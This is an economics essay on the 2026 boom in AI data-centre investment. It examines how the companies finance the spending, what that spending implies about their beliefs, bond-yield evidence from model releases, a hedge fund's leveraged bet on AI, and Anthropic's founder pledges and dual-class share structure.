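The figures in the last two columns date from the first half of 2026 and already look low for Alphabet, Google's parent company. In July it raised its 2026 forecast to between $195 billion and $205 billion (S&P Global, 2026). *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports an expected $300 billion for 2027. Some of the money pays for warehouses and offices, and the companies count leases differently, but neither comes close to explaining a fivefold rise in four years. The 2026 total is about 2.4 percent of American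 output, although the companies spend part of it abroad. The telecoms boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5 percent.

### How the companies pay

In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's capital expenditure was $51.4 billion, or 121 percent of the cash its businesses brought in, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). A year earlier, that share was about half. Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion by selling notes, sold $12.4 billion of new shares, and stopped buying back its stock. In June, it had announced that it had raised $84.8 billion in new equity.

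That quarter overstates the strain, because inventory, unpaid customer bills and similar items absorbed $17.4 billion of Alphabet's cash. Without them, capital expenditure would have been about 86 percent of operating cash flow. Over the first nine months of the year it was 104 percent, so Alphabet is spending roughly all the cash its operations generate and borrowing to spend more.

Much of what the companies owe does not yet count as debt. Alphabet's commitments total $1.08 trillion and extend past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). By March 2026, Microsoft had signed $196.6 billion in leases that had not yet begun, more than twice the figure nine months earlier.

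Alphabet could still stop building new data centres. It made a profit of $26.2 billion in the quarter, and without that spending it would soon have cash to spare. Oracle has much less financial flexibility. Wachter and Wachter estimate that it will spend $105 billion in 2027, while Oracle forecasts revenue of $90 billion for its 2027 fiscal year. In February 2026 it set up a $50 billion financing programme to pay for the expansion.

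### Why spending too much can look safer

Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that under-investing in AI was a far greater risk than over-investing. He reasoned that Alphabet could find other uses for surplus data centres. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in a podcast interview in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the greater risk was building too slowly and being unprepared when superintelligence arrived.

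Suppose a company is deciding whether to spend an extra $100 billion. If demand for AI turns out to be modest, it can recover $40 billion by using the equipment for something else, so it loses $60 billion. If demand turns out to be enormous, holding back is the mistake. The extra spending is worthwhile if the chance of enormous demand is greater than

loss from overbuilding ÷ (loss from overbuilding + loss from holding back)

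| If demand is enormous, a company that held back loses | Amount | Chance needed to justify building |
|---|---|---|
| The profit on the extra capacity | $100 billion | 37.5% |
| That profit and part of its existing business | $400 billion | 13% |
| Any share in the most valuable industry in history | $10 trillion | 0.6% |

All three companies could truthfully say that under-investing is the greater risk, but only the last row requires a belief in lasting exclusion. The statement is therefore poor evidence of that belief. Zuckerberg's remark is better evidence than Pichai's because he was talking about superintelligence rather than spare servers.

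The calculation changes for a company that borrows so much that overbuilding could bankrupt it. If bankruptcy would cost its owners $1 trillion and missing enormous demand would cost them $400 billion, borrowing makes sense only if the chance of that demand exceeds 71 percent. Someone who believed in the last row would borrow anyway, because holding back could cost $10 trillion and the chance would only have to exceed 9 percent. Heavy borrowing is therefore a better sign of that belief than heavy spending.

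Events have so far favoured Pichai. Google Cloud, which rents out computing, increased its revenue by 82 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to StorageNewsletter's *Alphabet* (2026), and more than doubled it to $30.7 billion in the third. Alphabet has been so short of capacity that it rents some from other companies at higher cost. It is not yet clear whether Zuckerberg's wager will pay off. Meta's spending for 2025 and 2026 comes to about $207 billion, close to the sum he was prepared to misspend.

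### The growth that would justify the spending

Wachter and Wachter worked backwards from the spending to what the companies must believe. They assumed that a company keeps building until one more data centre would only just pay for itself. In 2022 the five companies invested $155 billion. If their equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, that was enough to maintain a stock worth $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 they will have spent about $2,452 billion. The stock they want should grow in line with productivity, so

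productivity multiple = (2,452 ÷ 620 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75 ≈ 2.7

The 0.75 is the share of the old stock that survives the first year, and the 1.75 covers the larger stock plus three years of replacing what wears out. The companies are therefore investing as if productivity in the AI sector had risen 2.7-fold.

That alone would make American output about 5 percentage points larger by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then allowed for further jumps of the same size, with an even chance of one in 2029 and another in 2030. If both happen, output is 58 points larger and AI makes up 39 percent of the economy. The economist Daron Acemoglu, by contrast, estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7 percent over ten years.

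Only the 5 points come from the spending. The 58 depends on the two coin tosses, which Wachter and Wachter chose to represent extreme uncertainty and to match industry forecasts. Even the 5 points depend on their estimate for 2027, which makes up 44 percent of the total. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* calls the method a good measure of what AI firms believe, but says it needs many assumptions.

The companies could also be wrong, as Wachter and Wachter acknowledge, or they could be overbuilding because each hopes to beat the others. If five companies each build enough to serve 30 percent of the same market, together they have built 50 percent more capacity than customers will use, even if none of them has misjudged the technology. To test this, Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The multiple ranged from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1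 for Oracle. They take this as a sign that the implied jump is large in any case, but it doesn't rule out a race, because a company that expects to take its rivals' customers will want more data centres even if productivity stays the same.

### How a mistaken boom could leave something behind

A boom based on a mistake can still make an economy permanently richer. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, describes an economy of workers, who own nothing and spend their wages, and capitalists, who own everything and value wealth for its own sake. The richer the capitalists become, the more they save and the lower the return they will accept. AI capital does work that people would otherwise do, so as it grows, more income goes to the capitalists. They then save more, which allows the economy to sustain still more capital, a process Caballero calls the wealth-saving feedback.

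The feedback lets the economy settle in either of two states. The numbers below satisfy Caballero's equations but are only an illustration. Capital has a weight of one third in production and loses 4 percent of its value each year. AI capital can't exceed 20 units, because data, electricity and organisations' ability to use it are limited.

| | Low-capital state | High-capital state |
|---|---|---|
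| Conventional capital | 8 | 54 |
| AI capital | 0 | 20 |
| Labour, human and AI | 1 | 2 |
| Output | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Total wages | 1.33 | 2.0 |
| Workers' share of output | 67% | 33% |
| Interest rate | 4.3% | 1.4% |

The threshold between the two states is about 20 units of total capital. Below it, capital earns less than its owners require, so they let it shrink back to 8. Above it, capital earns more than they require, so they keep adding to it until it reaches 74. If investors price capital correctly, an economy that starts in the low state stays there.

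Investor optimism can make it possible to cross the threshold. When investors overestimate the return on capital, they bid up the price of capital, and companies build more in response. In this example, investors have to overestimate the return by about 1.3 percentage points a year at the start. The overestimate needed shrinks once AI is in use and falls to zero at the threshold.

Actual returns then disappoint investors, and their optimism fades. If this happens when the economy has 25 units of capital, prices fall but construction continues, whereas at 15 units prices crash and the economy returns to its starting point. Even investors who begin with a strong belief may abandon the boom before it has built enough capital to continue, if they learn quickly from bad results.

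Wages are 50 percent higher in the high state even though the workers' share has halved. AI doubles the amount of labour, but conventional capital grows faster, so each unit of labour has 27 units of equipment instead of 8. Capitalists finance the boom by consuming less while it lasts, and they buy at prices that later fall. If the boom fails, wages return to their old level but no lower.

The rise in wages depends on the limit to AI capital. Until the economy reaches that limit, AI labour grows in step with conventional capital and wages stay flat. With no limit, wages would stay flat and the workers' share would fall towards zero, which is close to what Trammell and Patel predict. Caballero also assumes that workers own nothing at the start, which is the class division that people in San Francisco fear. The capitalists are all alike, so the model doesn't include a race between them.

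Caballero applies one rate of depreciation to all capital, which may overstate how much of it would last if a bet on AI failed. About 60 percent of Alphabet's planned spending is for servers. At the rate Wachter and Wachter use, a server keeps 24 percent of its value after five years. A late correction would leave the buildings and power connections, but someone would have to keep replacing the chips.

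### Profit, defence, a bubble or lasting control

Companies might be spending this much because they expect an ordinary profit, need to protect their existing business from AI, are caught up in a bubble, or think the winner will stay in control for good. We can distinguish these explanations by looking at how companies use the computing power, but not by looking at their total spending.

Amazon and Alphabet are acting like suppliers who expect to earn money whichever AI lab wins. If they expected the winner to take everything, they would keep their best computing for themselves. Amazon has agreed to supply 2 gigawatts of computing based on its own Trainium chips to OpenAI, and 5 gigawatts to Anthropic. Alphabet trains its own frontier models but also sells its AI chips to others as complete systems. It has a large investment in Anthropic too, so it would gain something even if its own models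 lost. Google Cloud's profit margin of 36.2 percent suggests that supplying computing is already a good business.

Growth in Google Search revenue slowed from 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 17 percent in the second and 12 percent in the third. Some investors fear that people are asking AI systems the questions they used to type into Google. That would give Alphabet a reason to invest in AI even if AI earned less than search once did. But Alphabet also sells chips to other companies, which it doesn't need to do to protect search, so protecting search explains only part of the spending.

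The evidence for a bubble is mixed. Customers are paying and capacity is short, which was not true of much of the fibre-optic cable that companies laid in the late 1990s. However, some of the largest customers are AI labs that pay with investors' money, and Amazon both invests in OpenAI and supplies it. If investors stopped funding the labs, contracts that now look like solid demand would be worth much less.

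Investors have also become less enthusiastic. Alphabet's shares fell more than 11 percent after it published its third-quarter results, erasing over $280 billion of market value. One analyst, Luke Lango, thought investors were punishing the company for building with "shareholders' money instead of its own cash". The fall offers a test of Caballero's model, in which high share prices drive construction and lower prices should slow it. If Alphabet goes ahead with $300 billion of spending in 2027 whatever happens to its shares, its managers are probably acting on their own view of demand or of their rivals rather than on investors' enthusiasm.

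Meta is the most likely of the five companies to be competing for lasting control. Wachter and Wachter based their 2027 estimate for Meta on its stated intention to invest more alongside its superintelligence team, whereas they could base their estimates for the others largely on contracts, leases or revenue forecasts. That intention fits Zuckerberg's account of the risk, but Meta could also be investing to improve its advertising and avoid depending on a rival's models.

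Oracle comes closest to risking its whole business, but it doesn't train frontier models. It is betting that other companies will keep paying for data centres, and some of these customers pay in advance or supply their own chips. Its risk-taking is therefore better evidence of ordinary ambition than of a wish to own the future. Expected profit explains most of the five companies' spending, and defensive motives explain much of the rest.

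### A fund that bet on the forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner's investors knew they were betting on transformative AI. In his essay *Situational Awareness*, he had used past trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency to forecast that automated AI researchers could plausibly arrive by 2027 and might then make a decade's progress in a year or less. He also expected annual investment in AI to reach about $1 trillion by 2027, which seemed extravagant at the time. Wachter and Wachter estimate that just five companies will invest $1.09 trillion that year.

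Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund of the same name in July 2024, although he had never managed money professionally. Goldman (2025) reported in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher* that the fund had $1.5 billion by October 2025. It bought shares in companies that supply the AI boom, including the memory-chip maker SK Hynix and CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing. *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026) cites Wall Street Journal figures showing that the fund had gained more than 1,000 percent since its launch by June 2026.

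According to SpotGamma's *Anatomy of a Margin Call* (2026), the fund held up to four dollars of investments for every dollar of its own. At that level, a fund loses 80 percent of its own money if prices fall 20 percent, and all of it if they fall 25 percent. AI shares dropped sharply in July 2026, and the fund's lenders demanded more collateral. To repay them, it sold its public shares at a discount to Citadel, a much larger hedge fund. Son reports that the fund's assets fell from a peak of $45 billion to around $10 billion. The Financial Times puts them at more than $20 billion before the crisis, perhaps because it leaves out investments bought with borrowed money.

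Fortune (2026) reported that the trading firm Jane Street told prospective lenders how the fund's difficulties had affected its own finances. It also reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, sent subpoenas to banks about the fund's trading. Such an inquiry doesn't mean that the regulator suspects the fund of wrongdoing.

Aschenbrenner was soon buying again. Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*, reported a new $400 million bet in early August. At the end of September the fund owned more than $440 million of shares in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power for AI, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*. SharonAI's shares fell 58 percent in October, though the fund may have sold before then.

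The fund still has more than $10 billion, mostly in private companies. That includes an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. The fund's losses show that an investor can correctly predict how much companies will spend and still lose most of a portfolio by betting on it with borrowed money. They don't refute the essay, since AI shares can fall for a few months even if transformative AI is coming.

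Trammell and Patel advised people who want to catch up to take unusually large risks, and Aschenbrenner took them. But borrowing is a poor way to guard against ending up in a permanent underclass, because lenders can force an investor to sell before the transition arrives. Someone who mainly feared exclusion would buy shares outright and hold them. Borrowing makes more sense for someone who wants the largest possible gain, especially a fund manager, who usually keeps part of the clients' profits but doesn't refund their losses. By November 2026 Aschenbrenner was talking to banks about borrowing again.

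## What bond prices say about investors' beliefs

Aschenbrenner's fund is evidence of what one investor believed. Long-term government bond prices are better evidence of what investors as a group believe, because pension funds, banks, foreign governments and households all trade these bonds. *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argued that long-term real interest rates should be high if investors expect transformative AI soon. (EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors collectively know.) Real rates over 30 to 50 years were low at the time, so the paper concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

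### Why growth and extinction both raise rates

The argument uses the Euler equation for bonds from Maresca's model, extended from one year to h years:

u′(c₀) = β^h × (1 + r)^h × E[u′(c_h)]

The right side is again a household's expected gain from lending a dollar, now for h years at a real rate of r. An extra dollar will add little to the household's satisfaction if it expects to be much richer by then, and nothing if it expects to be dead. Either expectation shrinks the right side, so the household won't lend unless r rises.

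The table gives the thirty-year rate for a household with the preferences and β of 0.99 used in Maresca's model. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses the jump to 30 percent growth as its threshold for transformative AI that goes well.

| What the household expects over the next thirty years | Thirty-year real rate |
|---|---|
| Its spending grows by 2% a year | 3.0% |
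| An even chance that growth jumps to 30% a year after fifteen years | 5.3% |
| An even chance of extinction | 5.4% |
| A one-in-ten chance of either the jump or extinction | 3.4% |

With steady growth, the household spends 1.8 times as much after thirty years, and an extra dollar is then worth 55 percent as much to it as a dollar today. If growth jumps, it spends 69 times as much, and an extra dollar is worth about 1.5 percent as much. A household that considers these two outcomes equally likely values the future dollar at their average, about 28 percent. If it instead sees an even chance of steady growth or extinction, the average of 55 and 0 is also about 28, so the two forecasts lead to almost the same interest rate.

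In the last row, a one-in-ten chance of transformative AI within thirty years adds less than 0.4 percentage points to the rate, and ordinary economic news can easily move rates by that much. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't think transformative AI is likely soon, but poor evidence that they have ruled it out.

The test also requires real rates to rise with expected growth in practice, which earlier studies had not clearly found. Chow and his co-authors used inflation-protected bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and found that higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. These periods overlap, so the data contain only a few independent observations, but the authors got similar results from inflation forecasts for 89 countries.

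*AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that growth might not make an extra dollar less valuable if AI also created many new things to buy. One commenter replied that most investors who expected to become much richer would still expect an extra dollar to matter less, so low rates remain some evidence against AGI soon. That seems right for most savers, but someone who expects money to buy extra centuries of life after the transition would be willing to lend at a low rate today. People who take a permanent underclass seriously are more likely than most to expect money to have that use.

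### Yields fell when labs released new models

Looking at how interest rates change when news about AI arrives makes it easier to separate investors' beliefs about AI from everything else that affects rates. Andrews and Farboodi did this for American government bonds in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, much revised in July 2026). They studied 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

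A bond's yield is the annual return to an investor who buys it at today's price and holds it until the government repays it. Yields fell around the release of new AI models, on average by more than ten basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if the models had persuaded investors that explosive growth or extinction was closer. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation. The falls began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because labs often let outside experts try a model early.

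Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi used a permutation test to see whether chance could explain the falls. They picked random trading days, matching the number of real releases in each year, and measured how yields changed around those days. They did this 5,000 times and counted how often the changes were as extreme as those around the real releases. They also corrected for having tested many bonds, because one might have passed by luck.

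They then divided the releases into 17 after which Metaculus forecasters' median date for the announcement of the first general AI system moved earlier, and 13 after which it moved later. Metaculus defines such a system as a single one that can pass a hard version of the Turing test, control robots and do well on tests of knowledge. The table gives the probability of results at least this extreme if releases had no effect on yields.

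| Releases | From 15 trading days before to 15 after | From 30 trading days before to 30 after |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| The 17 that moved forecasts earlier | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| The 13 that moved forecasts later | 97.6% | 74.4% |

Economists usually want this probability to be below 5 percent. By that standard, there is good evidence that yields fell around releases that made AI seem closer, but not that they stayed lower for six weeks after releases in general.

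The permutation test assumes that labs choose their release dates roughly at random within a year, though a lab may hurry a release in response to a rival's. A second test avoids this assumption by keeping the real dates and shifting the bond data by up to 199 trading days. Over the shorter period, it gives probabilities of 8 percent for all releases and 3 percent for those that moved forecasts earlier. Over the longer period, neither result is statistically significant.

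The labs released models so often that every trading day in 2025 was within thirty trading days of a release. Andrews and Farboodi separate the overlapping effects with a regression that assumes every release affects yields in the same way. The results hold when any one date is removed, but removing some combinations of two or three dates makes them statistically insignificant. They also found no clear change in the price of Nvidia's shares or in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. It would be odd for a new model to change investors' view of the whole economy's future but not their view of the company that makes the chips. Share prices can stay flat if higher expected profits and higher required returns cancel out, but the lack of a clear change is still a reason for caution about the bond results.

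If yields fall on news that AI is closer, they should rise on disappointing news, but they didn't. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even the disappointing releases were good news in other ways. Metaculus also has a forecast of whether human-level AI will exist by 2040. The forecast probability rose by an average of half a percentage point around the 13 disappointing releases and 1.3 points around the other 17. Nearly all of this movement came in 2022 and 2023, because by late 2023 the forecast was consistently above 95 percent and had little room to rise.

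### What investors would have to believe

Andrews and Farboodi used a version of the Euler equation to convert the falls into changes in investors' beliefs. They assumed that a rise of 1 percentage point in expected growth raises the interest rate by about 2 points, compared with 1 point for the household in the example above. On that assumption, after the average release, investors lowered their forecast of annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, their estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or an end to scarcity) by 0.098 points, or both by smaller amounts.

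These numbers are small individually, but over 30 releases they would add up to a 1.47 percentage point fall in expected growth. If investors expected 2 percent growth before ChatGPT, they would now expect about half a percent, after three years of rapid progress in AI.

The other explanation, that the annual chance of an extreme outcome fell by 2.93 points, is no easier to believe. The chance would have had to start at 2.93 percent or more, which implies at least a 59 percent chance within thirty years. If investors had believed this in 2022, long-term real rates would have been far higher than the low rates that prompted *AGI and the EMH*. A falling chance of extinction also can't be the only explanation, because extinction would make ordinary and inflation-protected bonds equally worthless, and their relative prices also changed around releases.

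The first version of the study, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), had the same difficulty with a smaller set of releases, mainly from 2023 and 2024. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) reports that its estimates implied those releases together had lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points and the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 3 points. The new version reaches almost the same total with many more releases, so the estimated effect of each is smaller. It also drops the Chinese lab DeepSeek from the main sample and adopts Björkegren's method for separating overlapping releases. Andrews and Farboodi now call some of the assumptions behind their conversion implausible and discuss explanations that other economists proposed after reading the first version. In most of these explanations, yields fall because investors became more optimistic about AI.

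### Safer government debt

In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), Kung, Lustig and Paron argue that faster growth would make the American government more likely to repay its debts in full. The government repays its debt out of future surpluses, the amounts by which taxes exceed spending other than interest, and faster growth raises tax revenue much more than spending. They cite an official estimate that if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue but save only $43 billion in mandatory spending, such as pensions.

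They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of annual growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the government's debt, which is now about $32 trillion, and lower yields by about 70 basis points, though the same post also gives 101 basis points for this scenario. With an extra half point of growth, the debt would reach about 124 percent of the economy in 2055 instead of 172 percent.

This requires much more modest beliefs. The ten-year yield fell by 9 basis points over the fifteen days around the releases in the first version of the Andrews and Farboodi study. At 70 basis points for each tenth of a point of growth, investors would need to expect only about 0.013 points of extra growth per release.

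However, if investors had come to see the government as a safer borrower, the price of insurance against its default should have fallen, and Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in that price. Yields on corporate bonds also fell around the releases that brought forecasts forward, which is hard to explain if only the government had become safer. Another weakness, which Kung and his co-authors point out, is that Congress might give away any extra revenue in tax cuts, as it did in 2001 and 2003.

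Their calculation also applies much better to a moderate rise in growth than to the future expected by people who fear a permanent underclass. Tax revenue grows faster than the economy partly because rising incomes push households into higher tax brackets. If AI eliminated wages and the income went to capital owners, who often pay lower rates and can postpone tax by not selling their shares, revenue might grow more slowly than the economy, and the government would have more people to support.

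### Open and closed models

Nearly all the models in the Andrews and Farboodi study are closed, which means the developer keeps the trained model on its own computers and charges for access. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama. Björkegren added open models, examining 24 closed and 23 open releases from late 2022 to 2025.

Thirty-year bond yields fell by 13 to 18 basis points around releases of closed AI models and rose by 11 to 15 around releases of open ones, measured from fifteen trading days before the release to fifteen after. For all releases together, the effect was close to zero. These results weaken the idea that AI progress in itself lowers interest rates, because open and closed models use much the same technology. The difference between open and closed releases holds up well in Björkegren's checks, but the rise around open releases is less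 certain.

Open models are usually somewhat less advanced than closed ones, and many come from China. Björkegren found that neither a model's performance nor its country of origin explained the difference.

One possible explanation is that investors expect the two kinds of model to benefit different people. Closed models would leave more of the gains with a few companies, while open ones would spread them widely, as in Imas's comparison with electricity. If the gains spread, more people can expect to be richer, and by the Euler equation they would save less and interest rates would rise. Björkegren also suggests a simpler explanation, that open models lead many ordinary firms to borrow to install their own AI. Both would produce the same rise in yields, so the bond data can't show that investors are worried about who will own AI.

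### Two models with opposite predictions

In Maresca's savings-race model, expecting AI raises one-year interest rates to between 10 and 16 percent. In Maresca's 2026 model, the safe interest rate instead falls to nearly zero while economic growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, according to the abstract on Marginal Revolution. The equity premium, the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe bonds, rises from 6 percent to over 20 percent. Bond yields fall slightly at every maturity, even if companies adopt AI very quickly.

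Andrews and Farboodi explain that the later model gets this result by making households unequal. AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. The people whose choices set the price of safe bonds may get none of those gains, and their wages may become less valuable. They then expect to consume less in future, even though the economy as a whole consumes more.

Suppose the couple with $100,000 in shares instead owned none, and expected AI to reduce their spending by 1 percent a year. An extra dollar next year would be worth slightly more to them than a dollar today, and with β at 0.99 the Euler equation gives an interest rate of zero. If they expected their spending to fall by 3 percent a year, they would lend even if they got back 2 percent less than they lent. Their neighbours, with $2 million in shares, could borrow at these low rates to buy more shares. But the neighbours'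 future already depends on how AI turns out, so they would take on more of that risk only if shares offered a very high expected return. This is one way a near-zero safe rate can coexist with a huge equity premium.

Caballero's saving feedback would also lower interest rates in the long run.

The two Maresca models give different results for shares as well as bonds. In the 2025 model, the strategic premium leads households to accept a lower return on capital than on bonds. In the 2026 model, shares have to return over 20 percentage points more than bonds.

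The two models are compatible in theory because they start from different assumptions. The 2025 result comes from a contest for AI labour, and the 2026 result comes from differences between households. Both effects could occur at once in a real economy. People with spare wealth would want to borrow and buy AI shares before the transition, which would raise interest rates, while people who mainly feared for their wages would want safe savings, which would lower rates. The net effect on rates would depend on how much money each group had and on whether small savers thought buying shares could still improve their position.

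The two models make conflicting forecasts of what interest rates will do when people expect AI, so they can't both be right. Even if they mark the two ends of a range, as Maresca thinks, a range from nearly zero to 16 percent is too wide to tell us much about what investors believe. A rise in rates could come from a savings race or from an ordinary response to faster growth, and a fall could mean that workers are afraid or that investors have lost interest in AI.

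Very high interest rates would still be informative, but they have not appeared. In the first Andrews and Farboodi study, long-term Treasury yields averaged about 4.25 percent before subtracting inflation. Yields that low rule out an economy-wide savings race on the scale of the 2025 model. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates.

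A race among AI workers alone would probably be too small to see in these data. If 10,000 of them have $20 million each, as the investor Deedy Das estimated, their combined wealth is $200 billion, or about 0.6 percent of the value of U.S. government debt. Even if they were all saving as if a permanent underclass were two years away, bond yields might hardly change.

### Why real rates have risen since 2020

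Although yields fell around model releases, real interest rates are higher than they were in 2020. The natural rate is the short-term real rate that economists expect once temporary shocks to the economy have passed. Many estimates of it have risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020, after falling for decades. Federal Reserve officials disagree about whether AI has contributed to the rise.

Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, argued in 2026 that AI would raise the natural rate of interest because businesses would invest more to use the technology and households that expected higher wages would save less. He had already raised his own estimate of the natural rate modestly because of higher productivity. Stephen Miran, then also a governor, and Kevin Warsh, the current chair, argued that AI expands what the economy can produce so much that the Federal Reserve can keep interest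 rates lower without causing inflation.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, measured how much of the rise in the natural rate of interest happened around relevant news. They used four daily estimates of the natural rate, all based on government bond prices, and added up the changes in the three-day periods around each event. The table gives the average across the four estimates, from their low points in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025.

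| Days counted | Change in the natural rate, in basis points |
|---|---|
| All days | +116 |
| Around 52 news events about taxes, spending and government debt | +23 |
| Around 26 AI model releases | −28 |
| Around Federal Reserve meetings | −23 |

The natural rate fell around model releases in all four estimates, by 23 to 35 basis points in total. This supports the direction of the Andrews and Farboodi result using much shorter periods, which leave less room for unrelated news. The support is only partly independent because the two studies use nearly the same release dates. The falls are weakly significant in three of the estimates and not significant in the fourth.

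Christensen and Rudebusch's estimates exclude the term premium, which is the extra yield that investors demand for holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones. In *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, the bond manager PIMCO attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields around model releases to a lower term premium. If that is right, only about half of the fall reflects lower expected interest rates, which the Euler equation is meant to explain. PIMCO concludes that AI may be good for bonds over the next few years, but it sells bond funds and so has a financial interest in that conclusion.

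Christensen and Rudebusch call the overall rise a puzzle, because the increase on days without any of these events was larger than the overall rise. They mention geopolitical tension and new trade barriers as possible causes, since the natural rate seems to have risen in many countries. They also consider several explanations for why AI news might lower rates, such as uncertainty making people save more, but find no support for any of them in broader data such as saving rates. This also counts against a savings race, since households in one would be saving more.

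Their results don't refute Barr, because investors may learn about AI's demand for capital on days when no lab releases a model. Alphabet, for example, raised its spending forecast when it reported its quarterly results. Companies that build data centres compete with other borrowers for money, so their spending could push up real rates gradually even if yields dip each time a lab releases a new model. Christensen and Rudebusch acknowledge that news about AI may reach investors through earnings calls, rumours and gradual adoption. Their data also end in September 2025, before the five largest builders of data centres planned to double their annual spending.

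## Anthropic's pledges, public offering and training delay

A frontier lab's decisions give more direct evidence than bond yields do about whether hopes of a lasting lead drive the race. In early 2023, Anthropic used such hopes to attract investors. In a presentation quoted in TechCrunch's *Anthropic’s $5B, 4-year plan to take on OpenAI* (2023), Anthropic wrote that it expected its models to begin automating large parts of the economy and believed that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

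Anthropic slowed down in late 2026, when a company that still believed this should have been in a great hurry. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. A month earlier, the company had confirmed that its founders planned to give away most of their shares.

### The lead that has not appeared

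By the end of 2026, no lab had a lead that its rivals could not close. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The order among the leading labs was also unsettled. In September, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described Anthropic as winning the race, but in October, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, wrote that the company had struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter.

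The forecast could still come true. The "subsequent cycles" are only about to begin, and AI that does AI research might turn a lead of a few months into a much longer one. But if the best labs were pulling permanently ahead, Chinese developers would probably be further behind by now.

The presentation is also weak evidence of what Anthropic believed in 2023, because a young company that needs billions of dollars has a reason to tell investors that latecomers will have no chance. It does show that Anthropic expected the idea to appeal to investors.

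### Giving away shares and keeping votes

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged 80 percent of their equity to philanthropy. In a January 2026 essay explaining the pledge, Amodei warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). He takes the fear of extreme inequality seriously even though he is not at risk of poverty himself.

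The pledges are not binding. Anthropic called them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in the registration statement for its public offering, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The founders have not decided when they will give or to whom, and they may have to hold their shares for up to a year after the offering. Even OpenAI's profit cap, which did bind its investors, lasted only six years.

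The pledges are worth $112 billion at the offering price of $83 a share. The average founder had about $20 billion and would keep $4 billion after giving. If the founders follow through, their gifts, like those of Anthropic's staff, will show that they were not trying to own as much as possible, but not whether they expect a permanent underclass. The money couldn't replace many people's wages. Dividing $112 billion equally among Americans would give each a single payment of about $330, or $3,300 if the shares rose tenfold first.

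Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is more definite, since the company has already put 846.8 million shares into it, about 5 percent of the total. The board may add another 2 percent for each 50 percent rise in Anthropic's value. The fund could support nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. As with the Windfall Clause, the donation grows with the company's success, but Anthropic owns the fund and has not announced when it will pay anything out. Because the fund and the founders' pledges consist of shares, anyone who hopes to receive the money has a reason to want Anthropic to succeed.

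The founders can give away nearly all of this wealth without giving up control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally and no right to profits. A founder keeps a say in how that share is voted by keeping only 2 percent of the ordinary shares they had at the offering. The table assumes about 18 billion total shares, based on the offering price and a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

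| | Founders' part of the company | Votes from the Class F share |
|---|---|---|
| At the offering | about 9% | 50.1% |
| After giving away 80% | about 2% | 50.1% |
| After giving away 98% | about 0.2% | 50.1% |

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains how this control could lapse. If most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

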